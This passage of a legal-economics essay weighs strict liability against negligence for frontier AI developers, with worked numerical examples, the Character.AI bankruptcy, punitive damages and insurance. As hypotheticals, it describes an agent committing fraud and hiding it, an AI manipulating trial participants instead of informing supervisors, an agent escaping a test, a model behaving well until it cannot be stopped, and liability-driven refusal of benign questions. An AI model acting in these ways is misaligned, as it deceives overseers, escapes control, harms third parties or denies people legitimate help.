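In this formula, z is the activity level, such as the number of models a developer releases, and b(z) is the total benefit from them. The developer spends x on care for each release. The probability of an accident at that level of care is p(x), and h is the harm an accident would do. Each release therefore costs society x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) describe the same goal as maximizing the value of risky activities minus the costs of accidents and precautions.

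Both rules can lead a developer to take the right amount of care. Suppose a release would cause $6 million of expected harm without precautions, $2 million if the developer spent $1 million on them, and $1.5 million if it spent $2 million. The total cost of precautions and harm is lowest, at $3 million, when the developer spends $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both, so it spends $1 million to minimize the total. Under negligence, if courts require the same precautions, it makes the same choice, because it would owe nothing after spending $1 million but would face $6 million in expected damages if it spent nothing.

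The rules differ in who pays for the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer could release four models, which would earn it $10 million, $7 million, $4 million and $2 million. Each needs $1 million of care and leaves $2 million of expected harm. The gains from each release, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| Release | Earnings | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability | Society's gain if nobody else benefits | Society's gain if other people gain 2 |
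|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under negligence, the careful developer releases all four models, because each earns more than its $1 million cost of care. The fourth release gains the developer $1 million but causes $2 million of expected harm to other people. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm, so it releases only three. If nobody else benefits from the models, society gains $12 million from three releases and $11 million from four.

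Now suppose each release also brings $2 million in benefits to people who do not pay the developer. All four releases are then worthwhile, because society gains $19 million from four and $18 million from three. Negligence now gives the right result, since the developer makes all four. Under strict liability the developer still stops at three, because it pays for the harm to other people but receives nothing for the benefits.

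It does so only because the numbers happen to match. If the outside benefit were $500,000, the fourth release would leave society $500,000 worse off, and negligence would still permit it. In effect, negligence makes victims subsidize a careful developer by the amount of its residual risk. The subsidy is largest for the most dangerous releases, whether or not they benefit outsiders the most.

The model also assumes that courts can check every precaution. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might buy a safer crane because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old one if it thought a victim would struggle to prove that the crane clearly needed replacing. An AI developer makes many similar decisions, such as how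 many of its best engineers to assign to safety, and a jury could hardly judge them all.

Negligence also gives a careful developer little reason to look for safeguards that nobody has invented yet. Suppose $500,000 of research would find a way to halve the $2 million of expected harm from each release. Under strict liability, a developer with three releases would save $3 million in expected damages. Under negligence, it already owes nothing, and discovering the safeguard might only raise the standard it has to meet. This is probably the best economic argument for strict liability for AI, where much of safety is still a research problem.

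Negligence gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves if they expect to bear the losses that occur even when developers take reasonable care. Shavell thinks this advantage is usually less important than strict liability's effect on the people who create the risk. That seems right for most harm from AI. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records, but it can't avoid using computers, and a court can reduce the damages it recovers if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

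### Release as a careless act

The example assumes that a court applying negligence would never ask whether a careful developer should have released the model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) thinks courts broadly behave this way. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a system when so little was known about controlling it.

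On that view, a careful developer is not liable, however dangerous its release was. Ramakrishnan argues that the release itself can be careless, which would make the developer liable. One could describe releasing a model despite a large residual risk as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Even if a court preferred the first, it could still hold the developer liable under negligence law.

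He relies partly on *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a batsman hit a ball out of an English cricket ground and injured a woman on the road outside. The House of Lords ruled for the club because balls had very rarely gone that far. But Lord Reid thought that the difficulty of taking precautions was irrelevant, and that if cricket on that ground created a substantial risk, the club should not play there at all. His reasoning would not help a developer that argued nobody knew how to make its model safer.

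In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a diet drug case, Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug company's duty as a continuum, from warning patients, to giving stronger warnings, to withdrawing the drug or never selling it. A developer has a similar range of options, from publishing a model's known faults to keeping the model inside the company.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts seldom question ordinary driving. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier endangers more pedestrians for a trivial reason, yet few judges would let a jury hold him liable for that choice. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms that tolerate the usual risks of driving. He sees no similar tolerance for releasing a potentially dangerous AI system on the grounds that its behavior is hard to predict. A developer that made this argument to a jury might even face punitive damages.

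He is probably right about flagrant cases. If the fourth release in the example left $20 million of expected harm instead of $2 million, a jury could easily conclude that no reasonable company would have released it to earn $2 million. The original figures would be much harder for a jury, which would have to compare $2 million in benefits with $3 million in costs and be confident of both. The judge might not let the jury decide at all, since the Third Restatement's commentary recognizes that a court may rule that there is no duty when the plaintiff's complaint is that the defendant made the product at all.

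Negligence is also unlikely to limit how much activity a company undertakes. A company might run 100 copies of an agent or 100,000, with the same safeguards on each. The larger number creates more risk, but a jury would normally ask whether the company had been careful with the copy that caused the injury. Weil's argument is strongest here, because strict liability would make the company pay for the extra risk without anyone having to decide how many copies were reasonable.

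If courts could measure risks and benefits accurately, though, negligence would be the better rule. They could hold the developer liable for the fourth release if nobody else benefited from it, but not if other people gained $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable in both cases. The choice therefore depends on whether courts' or developers' mistakes would do more damage. A jury has to estimate both the risk and the benefits as an outsider, often years later. A developer facing strict liability knows the risk better than a jury does, but has no financial reason to count benefits that it cannot turn into revenue.

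### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Keith Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, treats these externalized benefits as central to the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks they are especially large for frontier models, which he compares to computers and the internet. The developer of a general-purpose technology usually receives only part of its value to everyone else.

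Weil thinks fears about innovation are overstated. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have very strong incentives to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. He compares this to making factories pay for their pollution even though they produce useful goods. His argument is a good answer to the claim that strict liability would end frontier development, which already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

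Ramakrishnan's concern, which is narrower and harder to answer, is that strict liability could change which customers a developer serves and which questions its models answer. Some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a developer might sell only to businesses even if the consumer market were equally profitable. A model might also refuse to explain the safe dose of a common medicine because a few users could use the answer to harm themselves. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models makes a similar point when it contrasts frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

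Shavell and Weil would use subsidies to deal with outside benefits. Shavell accepts that developers should receive something for the good they do others, but thinks that in principle it should be a subsidy combined with strict liability. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce such benefits. In the four-release example, a subsidy of $2 million per release would lead a strictly liable developer to make all four, and victims would still receive compensation.

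A subsidy for releasing a model does not reward any particular answer the model gives. Suppose users make 1,000 requests for code that finds weak points in a computer network. One comes from a criminal, who will use the code to do $50,000 of damage. The developer earns $1 per answer, and each of the other 999 users gains $100 beyond what they pay. Answering every request produces $100,900 in benefits, about twice the damage. But a strictly liable developer would still refuse them all, because it would earn $1,000 and owe $50,000.

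A $1 billion grant for developing the model would not change that decision, since the developer would keep the grant whether or not the model answered. A payment of $50 for each answer would change it, but some agency would have to decide which answers qualified and how much each was worth. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a system, and he does not expect a legislature to create one soon. He argues that judges should choose a liability rule that suits a world without these subsidies, since nobody currently pays them.

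Developers can solve part of the problem themselves by verifying the identities of security companies and selling them a less restricted model at a higher price. These companies would pay far more than $1 for useful code, so the developer would receive more of the benefit, and the identity checks would exclude many criminals. This would work less well for students, hobbyists and small charities, who may need the same help but could not pay much or easily prove who they were.

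Negligence would not remove the incentive to refuse either. Juries make mistakes, and even a developer that would win at trial may pay to settle. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this and suggests that judges dismiss weak misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Such rulings would protect useful answers but also end some valid claims before the victims had seen the developer's records.

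A narrower form of strict liability would avoid most of these drawbacks. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable when its model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The plaintiff would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended this conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides what it has done. The developer would have to pay even if the victims could not identify a precaution it had failed to take.

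The bill would not affect the 1,000 requests for code, because the criminal intended the attack. It would discourage a developer from releasing agents that commit fraud on their own, and few outside benefits depend on that behavior. Ramakrishnan's argument about externalized benefits is therefore much stronger against strict liability for misuse than against strict liability for this kind of malfunction, a distinction he largely accepts.

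He also accepts that some people injured by careful developers may have to go without compensation so that others can keep a valuable technology, although he objects to making victims investigate companies for the public's benefit. He considers the two morally different because paying the victims would itself harm others by depriving them of the technology. A stranger who never used the model could reasonably ask why she should bear the loss instead of the developer or the taxpayer.

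### Evidence from other industries

Vaccines are Ramakrishnan's main evidence that liability can suppress useful products. A vaccinated person protects others as well as herself, so manufacturers receive only part of the benefit. He thinks exposure to lawsuits, including strict products liability claims, probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. In 1986, Congress gave childhood vaccine makers substantial protection from lawsuits. Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom he quotes, concluded in 2015 that this protection had revitalized the market, leading to more research, new vaccines and partly stabilized prices.

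That history supports his concern about outside benefits, but it does not show that negligence is the solution. Congress also created a program, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence. They can therefore receive payment even if the manufacturer was careful, as they would under strict liability. A similar program for AI would have to define which injuries qualified, and a model can contribute to injuries in far more ways than a vaccine can.

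Broader studies suggest that liability's effect on innovation depends on the amount. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation among American manufacturers, and very high costs with less. Moderate costs may lead a company to design a safer product, while very high costs may lead it to abandon the product.

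Liability for one company can also affect others that depend on it. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied what happened when suppliers of the plastics in medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own innovation in plastics did not. A frontier developer supplies models to thousands of other businesses, so strict liability might similarly lead it to stop serving those with the riskiest uses, such as medicine.

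This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of replacing negligence with strict liability, because products liability mixes both. It gives some support to Weil's view that moderate liability need not reduce innovation, and to Ramakrishnan's view that companies may withdraw from particular uses when the potential damages are high. Nobody has comparable data on frontier developers, which have faced serious tort suits for only about two years.

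### Testing, logging and open-weight release

A developer that tests its model for dangers may create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan explains that a bad result can help a victim prove that the model caused her injury and that the developer knew of the danger, which may justify punitive damages. Car and chemical manufacturers have the same reason to avoid testing, but federal agencies can order them to test and report, while SB 53 requires much less of frontier developers.

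Neither liability rule removes this incentive, but they affect a developer's decisions differently:

| Decision | Effect of negligence | Effect of strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Omitting a standard test may be careless, but a bad result shows that the developer knew of the danger | Testing pays if it prevents harm that would cost more, but a bad result can still support punitive damages |
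| Publishing the results | Good results help show reasonable care | Good results do not defeat liability, and bad ones may help victims prove causation |
| Keeping logs | Failing to keep them may be careless | Logs help the developer stop misuse, but also help victims prove causation |
| Releasing open weights | The developer risks liability if it had no good reason for the release | The developer may pay less if victims cannot trace the harm to its model |

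Strict liability gives a developer a strong reason to run tests when it can act on the results, because it would have to pay for harm the tests could have helped it prevent. It gives the developer less reason to preserve or publish those results. Carelessness is irrelevant under strict liability, so causation is often the main issue left to dispute, and evidence of causation hurts the developer more. Under negligence, a developer can at least use a thorough record of its testing as a defense.

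Strict liability can give a developer a financial reason to choose an open release over a closed one, even when the open release would cause more harm. Suppose a careful closed release would cause $10 million of expected harm, and the developer's logs would let victims trace 80% of it to the model. An open release would cause $20 million, but victims could trace only 20% because criminals would run the model on their own computers. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $8 million for the closed release and $4 million for the open one, although the open release would cause twice as much harm.

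Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the careful closed release. If a jury would consider the open release careless, the developer would expect to pay $4 million for it and have a reason to keep the weights private. But if the developer had a good justification for the open release, such as enabling important safety research, it could release the weights without that cost.

This is one of Ramakrishnan's better arguments, though it depends on juries being willing to call an open release careless. Courts could also reduce the problem under strict liability by requiring less proof of causation when a developer chose a form of release that hides the evidence. Without such a change, strict liability for misuse could encourage the releases its supporters most want to prevent.

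### What lawsuits bring to light

Negligence suits may also influence developers by informing the public. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) disputes the usual economic view that only strict liability controls activity levels. Customers may stop buying from a company when they learn of the risks plaintiffs have uncovered, which gives the company less reason to continue the activity.

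In the four-release example, the fourth model earns $2 million and requires $1 million in care. If a lawsuit over an earlier model revealed alarming decisions by the developer, and customers' distrust cut those earnings to $500,000, the developer would not release the fourth model, even though negligence law did not forbid it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the residual risk directly, but a trial would reveal less about how the developer behaved.

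Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, adds that lawsuits produce information about what precautions cost and how well they work. Government agencies can produce it too, but he thinks courts have some advantages, including opponents with equally high stakes and greater distance from interest-group politics. Frontier AI developers badly need this kind of information. A negligence trial over a missing safeguard could show other developers whether it was worth installing, while a court applying strict liability would usually have no reason to consider that question.

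Some evidence suggests that reputation matters. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick's summary of several studies, which found that the risk to their reputation deterred companies more than the money they could lose in court. But one of the studies Fitzpatrick cites is about criminal fraud, and customers may be quicker to leave a company that cheats people than one that accidentally injures strangers.

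This limits how far Jacob and Shapira's argument applies to the most serious AI risks. As Weil points out, users who are harmed can stop buying the product, but outsiders have no such leverage. Parents may cancel a chatbot subscription after reading about *Raine*, but a software company whose coding agent works well may keep using it after learning that the same model helped to attack a hospital. Employees, investors and lawmakers may still react, but their reactions are less predictable than having to pay damages.

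Settlements also keep much of the evidence from the public, which is why Jacob and Shapira discuss whether courts should allow secret settlements at all. The value of negligence as a source of information therefore depends partly on rules about court records. Those rules matter less under strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm even if the public never learns why it happened.

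### Regulation before harm occurs

Lawsuits usually reveal risks only after someone has been injured. Ramakrishnan considers this the most serious weakness of relying on tort law, whichever rule courts adopt. Frontier developers have most of the expertise and information, so everyone else depends on them to discover new dangers. If liability makes some discoveries expensive for developers, it can interfere with their search for those dangers.

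He has become less confident in liability since 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now believes they are emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

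Short of that, legislatures could change the damages that a liable developer has to pay. Ramakrishnan suggests that they consider:

- extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm, or to take reasonable steps to do so;
- extra damages if it did not hire competent independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk;
- personal liability for directors and officers if it caused a catastrophe without having hired such evaluators;
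- extra damages or personal liability if it caused a catastrophe after omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented it.

These rules would increase the penalties for ignorance. The proposal about safeguards would depart from ordinary custom, because one careful competitor could expose the others to severe penalties. That might speed up the adoption of good ideas, but it could also make developers reluctant to try safeguards they might later want to drop. Ramakrishnan thinks the proposals deserve study but doubts they would fully overcome the incentives liability creates.

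Weil is more skeptical of regulation. Lawmakers have to agree on how large a risk is before they can decide what precautions to require, and experts disagree widely about AI's risks. Detailed rules give companies little reason to do more than comply, and an approval system gives them limited incentive to make a product safer once it is on the market. In his view, liability does not require agreement on the risk, because developers pay according to the harm that occurs. It also uses developers' expertise, since they can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm.

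His argument is persuasive for risks that cause frequent, moderate injuries, because developers can learn from early lawsuits and the damages show roughly how serious the problem is. It is less persuasive for a rare disaster, because a company may take an enormous risk for years without causing any harm, then cause more harm than it can pay for. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't avoid the disagreement among experts either, because a judge or legislature must still decide that an activity is highly dangerous before that rule applies.

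Regulation and liability can also support each other. In a 2025 paper with Dean Ball, a policy researcher, Ramakrishnan argued that one of regulation's main tasks is to help the public understand the risks of frontier AI. Required tests and incident reports would also help victims prove their claims, and liability could encourage developers to take precautions that regulators had not anticipated. Combining the two addresses more of the problems than either does alone, provided that reporting a danger honestly does not automatically leave a developer worse off than hiding it.

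### Certification in exchange for liability protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using regulation partly as a substitute for liability. The government would authorize and supervise private organizations, which would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would receive protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Certifiers could compete by offering different technical standards, inspection methods and costs.

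In his newsletter post *How Should AI Liability Work*, Ball grants that advocates of liability have a point when they hope for a "race to the top" on safety. But he thinks traditional regulation and tort law are both poorly suited to the period when advanced AI first arrives. A certifier could examine a company's whole approach to safety, including internal deployments, and update its standards as the technology changed. It could also help competitors share safety information, which might raise antitrust problems if they did so directly.

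Economic theory partly supports this exchange. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistaken court decisions make liability unpredictable and discourage innovation. When an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company, it may be better to gather information about the risks in advance and set safety standards. They conclude that compliance should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce its penalties.

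Under Ball's version, a certified developer could answer the 1,000 requests for code without fearing a $50,000 judgment, so it would have no liability reason to refuse the honest users. But the criminal's victim could no longer sue, even if the developer had been careless. Her safety would depend on whether the certifier had required good enough monitoring and identity checks before the attack, because the developer would have lost one of its main financial reasons to add them voluntarily.

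Competition among certifiers could make this worse, because developers might choose the least demanding one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government supervision would help if officials were willing to act against a lenient certifier. A partial version of the exchange would reduce the danger further. For example, certification could create a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could overcome with strong evidence. The developer would gain some predictability but keep some responsibility for what it had overlooked.

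Open-weight developers would be difficult to certify, because they give up much of their control over how people use their models. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risks, but that this could change. A certifier would have to decide when the risks had come to outweigh the benefits, and its decision would determine whether victims of misuse could sue.

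The protection would cover only harm from misuse by customers. If a certified developer's own agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's systems, the victim could still bring an ordinary tort claim.

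## Harm larger than the developer can pay for

A tort victim can't collect more than the defendant is able to pay. A company is judgment-proof if it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover. It goes bankrupt, its creditors divide what remains, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Damages beyond that point don't add to the deterrent, because an uninsured company with $5 billion in assets loses no more from a $200 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one.

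Many experts think AI could cause harm on that scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more under business as usual. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm of similar gravity. These estimates are opinions, and tort law would not compensate all the harm they cover. But even if the experts greatly overestimated the risk, losses of this size would exceed what most companies could pay.

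### Why insolvency can favor negligence

Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue against strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the company would then survive.

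Many economists accept that when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence can give it more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Enough precautions remove the company's liability altogether under negligence, whereas under strict liability they only make a ruinous judgment less likely. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers could tell its executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy. He expects lawyers to have less influence over risky decisions under strict liability, because they could not say this.

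He also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The risk is 2% at first, and the developer can reduce it by adopting one of three safety regimes. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the second or third regime, but he does not calculate how strong it is.

The following arithmetic is not his. It assumes that courts make no mistakes, that everyone knows exactly what precautions the law requires, and that a developer that fails to take them must pay for the whole disaster, up to its $5 billion. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

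| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society because it reduces expected harm by far more than it costs. But under strict liability the developer would choose the basic regime. The developer would then spend $10 million on safety and face a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million.

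Negligence does better if the law requires the advanced regime. The developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic regime, where it would spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, for an expected cost of $60 million. But if the law requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer would still choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

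Ramakrishnan is therefore right about the second regime but too optimistic about the third. Negligence can't make this developer spend more than $60 million on safety, however much harm the extra spending would prevent. It would lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. Strict liability would do the same once those assets exceeded $37.5 billion, so negligence has a real but fairly narrow advantage.

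Real courts would narrow it further. A developer would expect the advanced regime to be cheaper than the basic one only if it believed it had more than a 60% chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful. Jurors who had just lived through a $200 billion disaster might be hard to persuade.

The plaintiff must also prove causation by showing that better care would probably have prevented her injury. The advanced regime would prevent only half of the disasters that occur under the basic one, so she would narrowly fail. A developer could therefore spend $10 million, fall short of the legal standard and still owe nothing, unless the court relaxed the proof of causation as in *Zuchowicz*, the drug overdose case.

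Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule keeps part of the incentive that strict liability removes. But he expects developers to have only a small chance of winning under it, and the smaller that chance, the less reason they have to pay for precautions beyond the basic ones.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies, the chatbot company sued in *Garcia*, is an early example of an AI company that may be unable to pay its victims. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, which lets it keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its business. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company and Google had agreed early that year to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Other suits and government investigations continued. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million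 users faces bankruptcy*, the company hoped to resolve all of these claims together in the bankruptcy court. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also relays 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, according to which the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it would have been in serious financial trouble even without the lawsuits.

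The company announced the results of its auction on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the chatbot platform. Disney bid $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property and buy some of its legal claims against others. The court still had to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

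Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, so the two sales would raise about $45 million in cash. Injured people might not receive much of it, because in a bankruptcy lenders with collateral and the costs of the case are generally paid first, and tort victims usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors.

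Much of the company's value had already left with its employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters, says that 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, about four times the cash from the sales. Officials from 41 states objected that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, leaving them for a possible later ruling.

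An AI company's most valuable assets may be its employees, who can leave before the company's victims collect anything. Victims usually cannot claim those employees' later pay from a new employer. A developer could also deliberately reduce its exposure by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. This option weakens both strict liability and negligence, but companies have more reason to use it under strict liability because they cannot avoid liability by being careful.

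Character is limited evidence about frontier development, because it had stopped building its own foundation models and was adapting open-weight ones to save money, and the suits against it concerned injuries to individuals. But the suits show that a company can become unable to pay long before anything like a catastrophe occurs. A wealthier co-defendant then matters a great deal to plaintiffs, which helps explain why the mother in *Garcia* also sued Google.

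### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could sue over

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes. He believes most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, including human extinction. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened.

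In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. When it struggles to recruit participants honestly, it manipulates people into joining instead of reporting the problem to its human supervisors. People injured in the trial could sue for their own injuries. But a system that deceives people to achieve its goal might have caused much greater harm in another setting. Weil would make whoever was responsible pay for that risk as well.

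The size of the added award depends on how often such a warning accident would happen:

added award = (probability of the catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe) ÷ probability of a warning accident that leads to a successful suit

Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but ordinary damages would never make the developer pay it, because no company could pay $10 trillion and there might be no courts left to order payment. If the same release has a 1% chance of causing a warning accident, the award added to ordinary damages for that accident should be $10 million divided by 0.01, or $1 billion. The developer's expected payment from the added award is then $10 million, equal to the expected harm.

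The developer must still be able to pay $1 billion, but many more companies could pay that than $10 trillion. The method works best when warning accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one were 0.01% instead of 1%, the award would rise to $100 billion, and most developers would again be unable to pay.

Existing law makes such an award difficult. Most states allow punitive damages only for conduct that is at least reckless, and California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Even a careful developer can create a risk of catastrophe, so the damages Weil proposes would have to be available without malice or recklessness. They therefore fit naturally with strict liability.

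The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer was excessive when compensation was $1 million. It wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. If the victims of the warning accident received $50 million in compensation, a $1 billion punitive award would be 20 times as large. Reducing it to nine times compensation would leave $450 million, so the developer would pay for less than half of the risk.

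Weil could reply that the ratio is only a guide and that the Court has considered potential harm as well as actual harm. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt would not be a party to the suit over the warning accident, so a court that applied *Williams* strictly would probably reject most of the award Weil proposes.

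Weil also suggests changing how courts compensate deaths, which might lower the ratio. In many states, wrongful-death damages mainly cover the survivors' losses and put little or no value on the life itself, so the death of someone without dependents can cost a defendant little. If a broader measure raised the compensation in the example from $50 million to $112 million, the $1 billion award would fall just within a nine-to-one ratio.

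Legislation would avoid some of these difficulties, though it would not remove the constitutional limits. Weil wants lawmakers to announce strict liability and punitive damages credibly before the first suitable case, since developers can't respond to a penalty they don't expect. He would also divert part of each award into an AI safety fund, which would answer the objection that the first plaintiff would receive an enormous windfall. Several states already take a share of punitive awards.

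Calculating the award is a more serious problem. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from a one-in-100,000 risk, yet that difference would raise the award from $1 billion to $10 billion. A jury would also need to estimate how likely the warning accident had been, and a mistake there would change the award just as much. Weil fairly answers that ignoring the risk sets its price at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. That supports charging developers something, but an award based on such weak evidence could bankrupt one company while a competitor with a more dangerous model paid nothing through luck.

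The method also depends on a connection between small accidents and catastrophes. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on a filter that halved the chance of a warning accident but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If the award stayed at $1 billion, the filter would save the developer $5 million in expected damages. A court could remove the incentive to buy it by doubling the award to match the lower chance of a warning accident, but only if the court understood what the filter did. Some catastrophes might also happen without a warning accident, for example if a model behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

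### An economic model of extreme risk

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) reaches similar conclusions using an economic model of semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In the model, the AI and its human user can each cause accidents that injure third parties, and the AI may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. The manufacturer decides how much control to give the AI and how much to invest in safety research.

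They find that making the manufacturer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage it from giving the AI too much control. This can benefit society even if the manufacturer invests less in research as a result. The extra payment works much like Weil's punitive damages, because both use accidents that courts can deal with to influence a risk that courts cannot.

If research is "balanced", meaning it reduces the AI's risks generally, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research. If research targets the extreme risk specifically, liability can't achieve full efficiency. Regulation that limits the risk can then do better, according to the version Chen and Hua published in The Economic Journal.

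The distinction matters because frontier developers do both kinds of research. Work that makes a model more honest might prevent fraud as well as a catastrophe. Better security for the weights of a model that can design pathogens would do little for ordinary users, so suits over ordinary injuries would give a developer little reason to invest in it. Chen and Hua's model does not show how much of the danger from frontier models falls into each category, and it was not designed for a general-purpose system that criminals can misuse. But it suggests that punitive damages would work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

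### Compulsory insurance

Another remedy is to increase the amount a developer can pay. Weil proposes that legislatures require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced models. A law is necessary because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, since its premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

If the developer with $5 billion in assets must also buy $10 billion of insurance, victims can collect $15 billion. Assuming the premium equals the expected payout, the developer's expected costs under strict liability become $160 million for the basic regime, $125 million for the advanced regime and $215 million for the comprehensive one. It would therefore choose the advanced regime, which it would not have chosen under strict liability without insurance. With slightly more than $32.5 billion of insurance, it would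 choose the comprehensive regime, even though victims could still collect less than a fifth of the $200 billion in harm.

Insurance therefore weakens Ramakrishnan's argument that insolvency favors negligence. It also helps victims more under strict liability, because under negligence a careful developer's insurer would owe them nothing, however large the policy.

These benefits depend on the insurer charging less for better precautions. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, a developer's choice of regime would affect only its own $5 billion, and it would return to the basic regime. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that insurance can help mitigate harm from AI, and insurers already inspect factories and ships before setting premiums. But frontier models are harder to inspect, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to calculate the risk from.

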